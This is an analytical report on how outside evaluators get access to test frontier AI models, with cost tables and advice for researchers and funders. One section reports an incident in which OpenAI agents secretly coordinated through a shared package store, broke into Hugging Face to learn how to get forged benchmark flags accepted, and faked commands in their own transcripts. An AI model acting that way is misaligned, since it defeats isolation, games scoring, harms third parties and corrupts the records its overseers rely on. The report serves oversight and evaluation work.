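Developers also cap the number of tokens a tester can use per minute. AISI's protocol of ten attempts at 100 million tokens each can use a billion tokens. At an assumed cap of 1 million tokens a minute, that takes nearly 17 hours. If three outside teams share the cap equally, each needs 50 hours, so a team with five days could complete only two tests of this size. Raising the cap uses some of the developer's computing power while its own staff are also testing the model.

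Even a month before launch may be too short, or come at the wrong time, for the questions in the table. METR lists two exercises in which its staff attacked a company's system for monitoring its own agents. The first was at Anthropic in March 2026, and the second was at OpenAI in October, with a colleague from the non-profit Redwood Research. Each found new vulnerabilities and took three weeks, which would just fit into 20 business days. But Apollo's review of training at OpenAI will take four months.

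A company can also use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before deployment, so tests tied to a launch are not enough. AISI suggests testing at intervals instead, for example when a model in training exceeds the previous best scores, or when the developer gives a released model new tools. This would catch some changes that a single test before launch misses. An AI agent working inside a company can still do harm between tests, and investigators then have to reconstruct what happened from the records.

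### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified software weakness to retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI then invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose study of password-locked models is discussed earlier.

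METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, reports that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 1,200 of them found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages, and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week. About 700 joined the attack.

Many of the agents were unintentionally given impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The agents soon worked out how to forge the flags, but believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a forged flag. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

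OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents expected, so a forged flag would have earned full marks. Nobody could have learned this, or why the agents attacked, from Hugging Face's evidence of the break-in. The investigators needed the agents' private reasoning and OpenAI's account of how it had configured the test.

Testing OpenAI's products would have helped even less, because about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so the investigators couldn't query it either and learned about it only from records and staff.

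The investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data. This mattered because OpenAI had found the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen this way will contain many break-ins but may leave out agents that used the message board for something else. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, covering the agents whose records showed contact with the main board.

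To check how complete the records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. A company that left out awkward transcripts would have trouble passing such a check unless it also removed the messages.

The investigators next had to analyze about 1,300 transcripts. A transcript of 5 million tokens, a plausible length for this set, contains nearly 4 million words and would take a person about 250 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free model access from OpenAI. OpenAI raised their rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million.

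These agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. For example, when an attacker submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught any.

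The transcripts were not fully reliable. Some of the attacking agents had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. The fakes that investigators found were all small, obvious experiments, and better ones would have been harder to find. For questions about internal use, an evaluator therefore needs to know who could have altered the logs, including the agents whose work the logs record.

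The findings on the message board's scale deserve more trust than those on why agents did things. The investigators checked the count behind the scale findings in several ways, but their accounts of the agents' reasons rest on excerpts that another AI selected, and they often couldn't read enough of the surrounding transcript to verify them. They say they are less sure of their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can examine by hand, but that they could not have investigated it in the time they had without AI help.

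Many questions were outside the investigation from the start. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven, about matters such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The investigation did not cover

- how the behaviour arose in training, where agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May;
- whether the same agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
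- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes would help;
- the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13.

The first and third of these are probably what a regulator would most want to know. They concern OpenAI's decisions more than the agents' conduct, and investigators who are there by invitation are in a weak position to insist on them. METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They say this influenced some choices in the drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

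### What METR wants investigators to have

METR published a list of questions for such cases on July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, a full investigation would also trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects this to take weeks or months. It also sees a role for shorter inquiries that give the public the basic facts sooner, and its six days at OpenAI were one such inquiry.

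An incident investigation starts after the harm. METR had already tried a routine alternative for its pilot Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, in which several developers answered a questionnaire. OpenAI's updated answers during the GPT-5.6 Sol test came from the same exercise. A questionnaire takes a company little effort, and the evaluator can send the same questions to its competitors. But the evaluator has to trust the answers unless the company also opens its records.

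In October METR proposed going further, with three assessments it could carry out with a developer. One would cover alignment, including past incidents. Another, which METR calls control, would examine whether the company's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. The last would measure how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

METR wants broad access for this. Mother Jones quotes its view that outside experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the code used in training. METR also wants private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about what a company withheld. Private interviews matter because outsiders don't know which records exist, and an employee may be the only person who can tell them that an important one is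 missing.

### Anthropic lets METR in

Anthropic came closest to this on October 15. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing what they cover.

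Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company prefers letting independent evaluators see the evidence to publishing it. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially valuable, such as details of training. An outsider who sees everything relevant can give the public a reasoned conclusion without revealing the details to competitors.

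METR's arrangement is the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

| Level | What the evaluator can see | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | What it needs for one narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More internal information | Its findings, without approval, subject to redactions that it can challenge in public |
| Third | Roughly what an employee on a risk team can see | Much the same as at the second level |

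SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the first level of access and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic may give it more access later. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with other groups, including Hugging Face.

These levels differ from the black-box, grey-box and white-box scheme, which describes what an evaluator can do to a model. An employee can read incident reports and talk to colleagues, but can't necessarily retrain a model or inspect all of its internals. Even METR probably doesn't have full white-box access, because the architecture is off limits.

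METR used private data to review Anthropic's published claims about automated AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had much less basis for the second finding.

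However, readers can't check most of the reasoning. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR describes the important redactions in general terms and says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. A second expert given the same files might therefore reach a different view, but outsiders currently have no way to check.

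### OpenAI's four pilots

On September 12, after Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access" too. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Staff and limits | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI may have confidential evidence removed |
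| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring may follow | The first phase covers one training run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with staff whom OpenAI has approved | Findings about released models only, after redactions |
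| Goodfire, which studies the internals of models | Training runs, to monitor them and find faults | Researchers working inside OpenAI | Lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The material available to Apollo and METR is much better than in an ordinary pre-release test. Apollo will see the results of training runs, including the model's reasoning and rewards where available, and can send prompts to checkpoints from the middle of training. METR can sample checkpoints and read the alerts from OpenAI's monitors. This is the right kind of evidence for three of the four questions in the first table, and Apollo's plan also covers internal use.

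The conditions at OpenAI are tighter than at Anthropic. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only after confirming it independently or getting a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI can withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to withhold something merely because it is unfavourable.

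Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to a large number of past transcripts. It can't publish results about internal-only models, so the public won't learn what it finds about the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face. A board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI's parent foundation will receive the complete report. Transluce will also publish what access it requested and what OpenAI granted or refused.

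Critics accuse OpenAI of breaking Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow tasks and can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called the promise an overstatement that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees, so he is not neutral, but he knew the earlier arrangements first-hand.

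OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with assessors, says they will get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they examine.

The critics are right about the promise itself. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed. Whether the access is enough depends on the claim being assessed, as it does with access to a model. Transluce can judge the quality of a set of tests without reading Slack. But an assessor checking a claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use needs the freedom to look beyond selected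 files and approved interviews, because the evidence against it may be in material that nobody thought to include.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and agrees that it falls short of the pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Such work may help make models safer, but it gives the public less assurance than an independent report if its main audience is the developer's own staff.

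### Who can insist on seeing the records?

All these evaluators need the company's permission to do their work. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Experts quoted by Reuters consider this a threat to independence even when the evaluator takes no payment, as with METR and Transluce. A company can also decline to renew an arrangement after an unwelcome report.

Government institutes, like private evaluators, have mostly tested models by agreement with the developer, and for o3 OpenAI listed them alongside METR and Apollo. Their advantage is in subjects such as weapons and state hacking, where the relevant knowledge may be secret. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says that outside assessment may be particularly helpful in classified areas, where a company may lack the data or expertise. An institute with security clearances can write test questions that METR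 or a university couldn't, but it may also have to keep the results secret. Private groups can specialise in problems such as deception and work with several companies, and their reputation depends on what they publish.

The autumn's arrangements depend on companies keeping their promises. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its pilots support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to independent assessment of their safety controls. The accord is voluntary, so a company that let its assessors see very little would face criticism but no legal penalty.

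California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to state how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing it. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which is one of the few legal duties aimed at models the public never sees. As passed, the act did not require an independent audit, and a developer that had used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

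The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. It is less clear that this power covers everything a company's agents have done internally, but the Commission can also demand documents and information.

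Outsiders can also get internal evidence through the courts. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The state can ask a judge to order the company to hand over internal records and make employees testify under oath, which no embedded evaluator can do. That process often takes years, and a court may keep much of the evidence sealed.

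## How should an outside researcher choose a problem?

The table sorts twelve evaluation questions by the input that limits them. The costs are rough estimates, based mostly on prices in earlier sections, and exclude researchers' pay.

| Question | Limiting input | Rough cost | Permission needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a benchmark's scoring rule reward the right thing? | Judgement | Under $1,000 | No, if the tasks are public |
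| Did a leaderboard's software score its agents correctly? | Judgement and published logs | A few days' work | No, if the logs are public |
| What share of a public benchmark's tasks are faulty? | Expert reviewers | $5,000 to $20,000 for a random sample | No |
| Is a 3-point gap between two models on a question-and-answer benchmark real? | Tokens | $260 to $500 | No |
| Does one model beat another as an agent, across several scaffolds and repeated runs? | Tokens | $600 to $22,000 | No |
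| Can a released model do a job that takes a person a week? | Tokens | $12,000 to $200,000 for ten attempts | No |
| How dangerous can an attacker make an open-weight model by retraining it? | GPUs and training skill | $500 to $60,000 a week | No |
| How long do skilled people take over twenty 40-hour tasks? | Skilled people | About $480,000 | No |
| Does a model help novices do laboratory work? | Volunteers and a laboratory | About $2 million | Yes, to switch off safety filters |
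| What share of a private benchmark's tasks are faulty? | The tasks themselves | $5,000 upwards | Yes, from the owner |
| How much could a jailbreak get out of a closed model? | A helpful-only version | Thousands of dollars upwards | Yes |
| Did training reward a closed model for hiding mistakes? | Company records | Several people for months | Yes |

A researcher can use the table to rule out questions they can't afford or won't get permission for. Choosing among the rest depends partly on who else would do the work.

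### Why a lab might leave work to outsiders

A lab may be better than outside researchers at every kind of evaluation and still benefit from leaving some of it to them. The reason is what economists call comparative advantage, which depends on how much of one kind of work a team gives up to do another.

Suppose a lab's evaluation team could complete either six benchmark audits in six months or three studies of the upper limit of a dangerous ability. In the same time, an outside team could complete either four audits or half of one upper-limit study. The lab would give up two audits for each study, while the outside team would give up eight.

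| | Audits | Upper-limit studies |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams split their time equally | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 |
| Outsiders only audit; the lab does one audit and spends the rest of its time on studies | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2.5 + 0 = 2.5 |

The second arrangement produces the same number of audits and 0.75 more upper-limit studies. This gain depends on the lab spending the time it saves on those studies, and it might assign the team to its next product launch instead. The gain also depends on the outsiders' access. If the lab lent them a helpful-only model and they could then complete two studies in six months, they would give up two audits for each study, as the lab does, so neither team would gain by specialising.

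This reasoning leaves out who does the audit, and readers have good reason to trust some auditors more than others. Brundage and colleagues describe a conflict of interest at developers, which must judge whether a model is too risky to release while competing to release first. Safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or approve a model early.

The conflict of interest matters even if everyone is honest. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, as METR pointed out in a review. Those people know the work better than any outsider, but they work for the company selling the model.

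Developers also choose which details to publish in a system card, the technical report that accompanies a model. After OpenAI raised some of the scores it had published for GPT-6 Astra, the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that companies can quickly re-run evaluations under different conditions, which helps their marketing. They didn't show that OpenAI had done this. They also complained that the system card left out the number of items in OpenAI's internal hallucination test, which outsiders need to work out the margin of error.

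Outsiders can have conflicts of interest too. Some compete with the company they criticise, and others hope it will give them access next year.

### A procedure

A researcher can put each candidate project through six steps.

1. Write the claim as one sentence, naming the model, the conditions and the date.
2. Find the cheapest evidence that would change a sceptical reader's mind about it. An existing log or answer key may do as well as a new experiment.
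3. Name the limiting input. If it requires permission, get that in writing before paying for anything else.
4. Ask who else would do the work and publish it. A lab may do the same audit and keep the result to itself.
5. Ask who would act on the result. If nobody can name a person who might change a score, a test or a decision, the project probably needs a different claim.
6. Ask whether the result will outlast the current models.

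The second step can save a lot of money. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a general-purpose scaffold trailed one built for τ-bench by 13 percentage points on 41 airline tasks. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined the leaderboard's published logs instead of running both scaffolds again. The scoring program had graded 98% of the specialised scaffold's attempts but only 51% of the general one's, because it grades an attempt only when the conversation formally ends. The general scaffold often stopped without triggering that ending, and the leaderboard recorded those attempts as failures.

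When Liu graded them under the benchmark's own rule, the general scaffold's score rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass without changing the booking database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues had already pointed out this weakness, which makes even the corrected score a doubtful measure of ability. On the tasks that require a change to the database, the score rose from 28% to 33%. Liu audited two leaderboards in a few days without running a model.

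### Two people, $30,000 and six months

Suppose two researchers have $30,000, not counting their own pay. They are choosing whether to audit the validity of a benchmark that system cards cite, compare agents over repeated runs, or estimate an upper limit on a closed model's biological capability.

For the audit, their claim might be that at least a tenth of the benchmark's tasks reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. They could spend the first two weeks on nearly free checks, such as scoring an agent that does nothing, reading published logs, and looking for faults already found in similar benchmarks. Then they could draw 80 tasks at random and have two specialists each spend an hour on every task at $100 an hour, for $16,000. A third specialist might have to settle 20 disagreements, for another $2,000. If 20 of the 80 tasks turned out to be faulty, the 95% Wilson interval would run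 from 17% to 35%, well above a tenth.

That leaves $12,000 for correcting tasks and running a few models on the corrected versions. Both the benchmark's owner and the developers that cite the benchmark could act on the result. The audit would also remain useful for interpreting old system cards after a harder test had replaced the benchmark. The estimate of an hour per task suits coding problems but would be far too low for research mathematics.

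The agent comparison is affordable too. Testing two models in three scaffolds, with eight runs of each combination, takes 48 runs of the benchmark. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average prices of $13 to $450 per benchmark, that costs $624 to $21,600. The true cost may be lower, because Liu also found that the leaderboard had counted some model calls twice, exactly doubling the recorded token use in 70 of 134 runs.

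This project does worse on the later steps. A finding that one model beats another may be out of date within months, and better-funded groups already compare agents. The project would suit the two researchers if they were helping a hospital or small company choose a product next month. A finding about method would last longer, but Hardy and colleagues have already done much of the work on how scaffolds affect rankings.

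The third project fails as it stands. To claim that a model can't give a novice meaningful help with a dangerous organism, the pair would need a helpful-only version, strong elicitation and probably human participants. The novice trial described earlier cost more than 60 times their budget. Developers also have established testers such as SecureBio, which has done several pre-release biosecurity assessments, including one of GPT-5.6 Sol. Two people without a track record could spend the six months asking for access.

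### Narrowing the biological claim

The pair could study a product's safeguards instead of the model's limits. They might claim that, in a named month, the version on public sale gave usable answers to fewer than 1% of hazardous questions of a specified type when asked directly. If they asked 300 such questions and got no usable answers, the upper limit on the rate of usable answers for that type would be about 1%, by the rule of three.

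The tokens for 300 answers would cost about $30, at 5,000 tokens per answer and $20 per million tokens. Most of the money would go to biologists. If writing each question and grading its answer took 20 minutes, the work would take 100 hours and cost $10,000 at $100 an hour. A second grader might cost a few thousand dollars more. The researchers would also need a biosecurity specialist to decide what is safe to write down and publish. A company's terms of use may forbid such questions, so the researchers should ask the company first. Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers and developers to give good-faith researchers legal protection for this kind of work.

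SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a larger project of this kind. Models that refused too much mostly refused harmless questions close to the dangerous ones, rather than harmless biology in general. Results also changed dramatically during the three months the team took to finish the evaluation and write it up. The pair should therefore date their claim and repeat the test just before publishing, which takes almost no extra effort once they have the questions.

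SecureBio's report on pre-release checkpoints shows how to state the limits of such a finding. The models regularly steered risky requests towards safer answers, although rewording a request could weaken their refusals. SecureBio had not tested jailbreaks systematically, so it said it was uncertain whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated user.

With fewer resources, a researcher can instead test whether a developer's published evidence supports its conclusion, which takes careful reading but no special access. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a standard for what developers should report about chemical and biological benchmarks, written in consultation with 23 experts, some of them from frontier companies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found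 that each gave useful details that the others left out. This kind of review can't establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, but it can show that the developer hasn't done so.

The benchmark audit is the best of the three projects for most pairs of researchers. A pair with a biologist might prefer the narrowed claim about safeguards, or could combine the two projects by auditing a biology benchmark. Epoch AI found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of the biological risk evaluations in Anthropic's model cards, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's. An error in a widely used set could therefore affect several companies' safety claims.

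### Does anyone act on outside critique?

The record only partly supports the objection that companies and benchmark owners ignore outside critics. Benchmark owners have responded more visibly than companies have.

Liu reported three errors to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard on September 3, 2026. By October 7 its maintainers had reproduced all three and added warnings to the website, but hadn't changed the scores or costs. Anyone who had already copied a number into a paper would not see the warnings. Liu also reported faults in the software of τ-bench and a later version, τ²-bench, but had received no reply from the maintainers of either by November 3.

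A critique of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, got a fuller response. FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools, found that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's makers did their own check, found about 18%, and revised their paper. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that the makers accepted only questions that frontier models failed. A question with a wrong answer key easily passes that filter, so the filter is a likely source of such errors, although the paper doesn't present it as one.

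*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that the team behind ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, released a corrected version after checking problems flagged by BenchGuard, an automated auditing tool. The reported scores moved by two points or less, mostly upwards.

Fixing a fault in one benchmark doesn't always lead to fixes in others that share it. Coding benchmarks give a model a copy of a software project from before a bug was fixed. If the copy still contains the project's later history, the model can look up the answer. Someone reported this leak in SWE-bench Pro, and Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* later found it in Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench, along with a smaller one in SWE-bench Multilingual. Epoch AI deletes the later history before it runs SWE-bench Verified.

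Influence on companies is harder to trace. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it cited its own audit and no outside ones, although researchers had already shown that weak tests in the benchmark let wrong fixes pass. Outsiders also hadn't all agreed on how flawed the benchmark was. Epoch AI had confidently estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, while OpenAI's audit implies at least 16%.

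The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists edits on three dates in February, including a score lowered from 70.7% to 70.6%. So companies do correct these documents, but the log doesn't record who noticed the errors.

One case suggests that outside criticism may influence company policy. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* was written by a critic who had argued that companies' reports didn't support their claims that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities. Within about three months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were saying that their best models might have such abilities and that they were relying on safeguards to prevent misuse. The critic may have contributed to this change, but the models were also improving, which could have forced it without any criticism.

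Testers with special access have the clearest influence on releases. According to Brundage and colleagues, the British and American government institutes found safety problems before launch, which developers then fixed. Those testers reported directly to people who could fix the model before its release.

These are only the documented cases, so they don't show how often critics succeed. They do suggest that critics should make their findings easy to reproduce, as Liu did by releasing the scripts, and supply a correction. A critic can also ask the benchmark's owner before starting what evidence would lead to a change. If the owner doesn't answer, the audit may still be worth doing for the benchmark's users.

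### Crowded fields and short-lived benchmarks

Famous benchmarks attract many critics. FutureHouse examined part of Humanity's Last Exam, and *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later systematically checked and revised the exam. Another general audit would probably add little.

Some kinds of audit are less crowded, though. Most audits examine questions and answer keys, and Liu argues that researchers rarely recheck the software that runs, grades and records an agent's attempts. An outside researcher could also take a known fault, such as the leak Poolside found, and look for it in every similar benchmark. A second audit of the same tasks can also be useful when the first result matters and might be wrong, as with Epoch AI's early estimate for SWE-bench Verified.

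Benchmarks can also become too easy before a critique appears. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. A six-month audit begun when the benchmark was new would have come out near the end of the benchmark's useful life.

It helps to work in stages. The pair in the example could publish the results of their free checks after a month and the full error rate later. Errors in a benchmark also matter more as scores approach the top, because readers then have to decide whether the model or the test is responsible for the remaining failures. Faults also recur from one benchmark to the next. OpenAI found the same kinds in SWE-bench Verified and in the replacement it had recommended. A critic who explains why a fault arises can therefore help the makers of the next benchmark, even if the current one is no longer useful.

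### When AI models can do the critique

OpenAI says evaluation flaws have recently become easier to find because models can now inspect tests and failed attempts in depth. If so, a project that takes two people six months today may soon take anyone an afternoon.

Models are already useful reviewers. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a mathematics benchmark in which an AI-assisted review flagged 16 possible issues. The contributors revised 12 questions and the organisers dropped three. During later testing, contributors corrected four more answers, changing three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

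Those three corrections were probably right, since the contributors agreed to them. But a review that starts from a model's disagreements with the answer key will miss any question where both have the same wrong answer. It will also tend to raise the score of the model that did the checking. An outside auditor can reduce this bias by having people review a random sample, including questions where every model agrees with the key.

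Models are worse at repairing questions than at finding faults in them. *BenchMarker* (2026) tested whether three models could fix badly written questions in TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions. According to *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), the share of questions with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but the revisions introduced new flaws into 56% to 68% of the questions. *BenchGuard* recommends that a person approve every repair, because changing a task can change what the benchmark measures.

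Auditing software can have faults. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a program that was supposed to change the format of questions. When the team checked it against the scoring code, they found that it had left every multiple-choice prompt in TruthfulQA unchanged. An audit with this fault would find that models weren't sensitive to format, even though the format had never changed. Liu's first report also had a faulty rule that missed 73 graded attempts, and Liu later corrected it publicly.

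Cheap AI review therefore weakens the case for projects that only list suspected errors. It also makes expert confirmation more valuable, because there will be more suspected errors to check. The two researchers should plan to spend most of their money on experts who can tell real errors from false alarms.

### Would they do more inside?

The remaining objection, that able researchers would achieve more by joining a lab or an evaluation organisation, is right for some of them. Someone unusually good at training models or drawing out their hidden abilities will find few outside projects that use those skills fully, and only people with permission can work on the questions at the bottom of the table.

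How much a person adds by joining a lab or an evaluation organisation depends on who would otherwise get the job. If a lab could hire somebody nine-tenths as good, the better candidate adds only a tenth of their output. Evaluation organisations may have fewer good candidates to choose from. METR learned from Active Site's biology trial that good staff were harder to find than money, so one more capable evaluator could add a great deal. These organisations can also offer more independence than a lab, as well as posts inside developers.

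A lab employee can fix a bad test before anyone relies on it, which is often better than exposing it afterwards. But the employer may not let them publish their findings, and readers may discount the findings that are published. A statistician, a biologist or an experienced software engineer gives up less by staying outside a lab, because much of the work that needs their judgement uses public material. Researchers who are unsure can start with a short audit, which takes only a few weeks and, if it goes well, gives them something to show an employer.

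## How should a funder divide its money?

A funder can pay for several kinds of work at once, unlike a researcher, who usually takes on one project at a time. It first has to know which grants will lead straight to research and which depend on a company's permission.

A grant can pay for anything that is for sale, including staff time, human trials and private test items. Access to helpful-only models, training logs and time to test before a launch still depends on the developer. Money can make these easier to get, but its effect is less predictable.

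### Paying towards access

Developers are more willing to give access to an evaluator they trust to keep secrets, and earning that trust costs money. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a code name. METR (2026) also reports that in March somebody stole one of its keys for using public models, and that attackers later probed its public-facing systems. It investigated with security consultants, which a two-person group could hardly afford to do, and believes that nobody reached sensitive information.

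A funder can also help evaluators make better use of a short testing window by paying them to build and check tasks in advance. An evaluator with a week before launch can then spend it running the tasks.

Shared standards would save each evaluator from negotiating alone. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI gave each of its four assessors different terms, with very different amounts of time and access. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) A funder could pay lawyers and evaluators to draft a standard contract. Developers might not sign it, but it would make it obvious when one of them refused a usual term.

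Brundage and colleagues offer a possible basis for such a contract. They define four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor must take on trust from the company. The best current practice reaches only the first level, and they want the leading developers to reach the second soon. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so Brundage and colleagues ask philanthropists, governments and companies to fund the missing research. Some of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could receive this funding.

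Governments can change access to models much faster than a grant can. TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* reports that in autumn 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on giving American models to the UK's AISI, so AISI can again test them early. The EU's AI Office gained binding powers over frontier AI on August 2, and Founders Pledge, which advises donors, describes it as the first regulator to have them. A regulator still needs people who know what to ask for. The office already pays METR for technical help in assessing the risk of losing control of AI, and a foundation could pay for similar help elsewhere.

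### Who is already paying

Some evaluators now have far more money than they did two years ago. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, about half of it on pay, according to its tax filing (reproduced in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*). In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is more than eight times its 2024 spending, although donors may pay it out over several years.

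| Recipient | Amount | When | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $13.6 million | 2024 | Donors |
| METR | About $71 million in commitments | Six months to August 2026 | Donors |
| Epoch AI | $8.5 million | April 2025 | Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker |
| Epoch AI | $22.7 million | October 2026 | Coefficient Giving |
| LMArena | $150 million | January 2026 | Investors |
| Accenture's work with Anthropic | At least $1 billion from each company | Five years from September 2026 | Anthropic and Accenture |

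Large grants to evaluators are mostly for general support, with a small part for computing. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists one grant specifically for computing, $600,000 from Coefficient Giving in July 2026. One evaluator can depend heavily on one donor: Coefficient Giving has provided about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in donations with amounts stated on that page.

Governments fund this work too. AISI supports METR, and the British government has put £100 million into the AI Biosecurity Lab.

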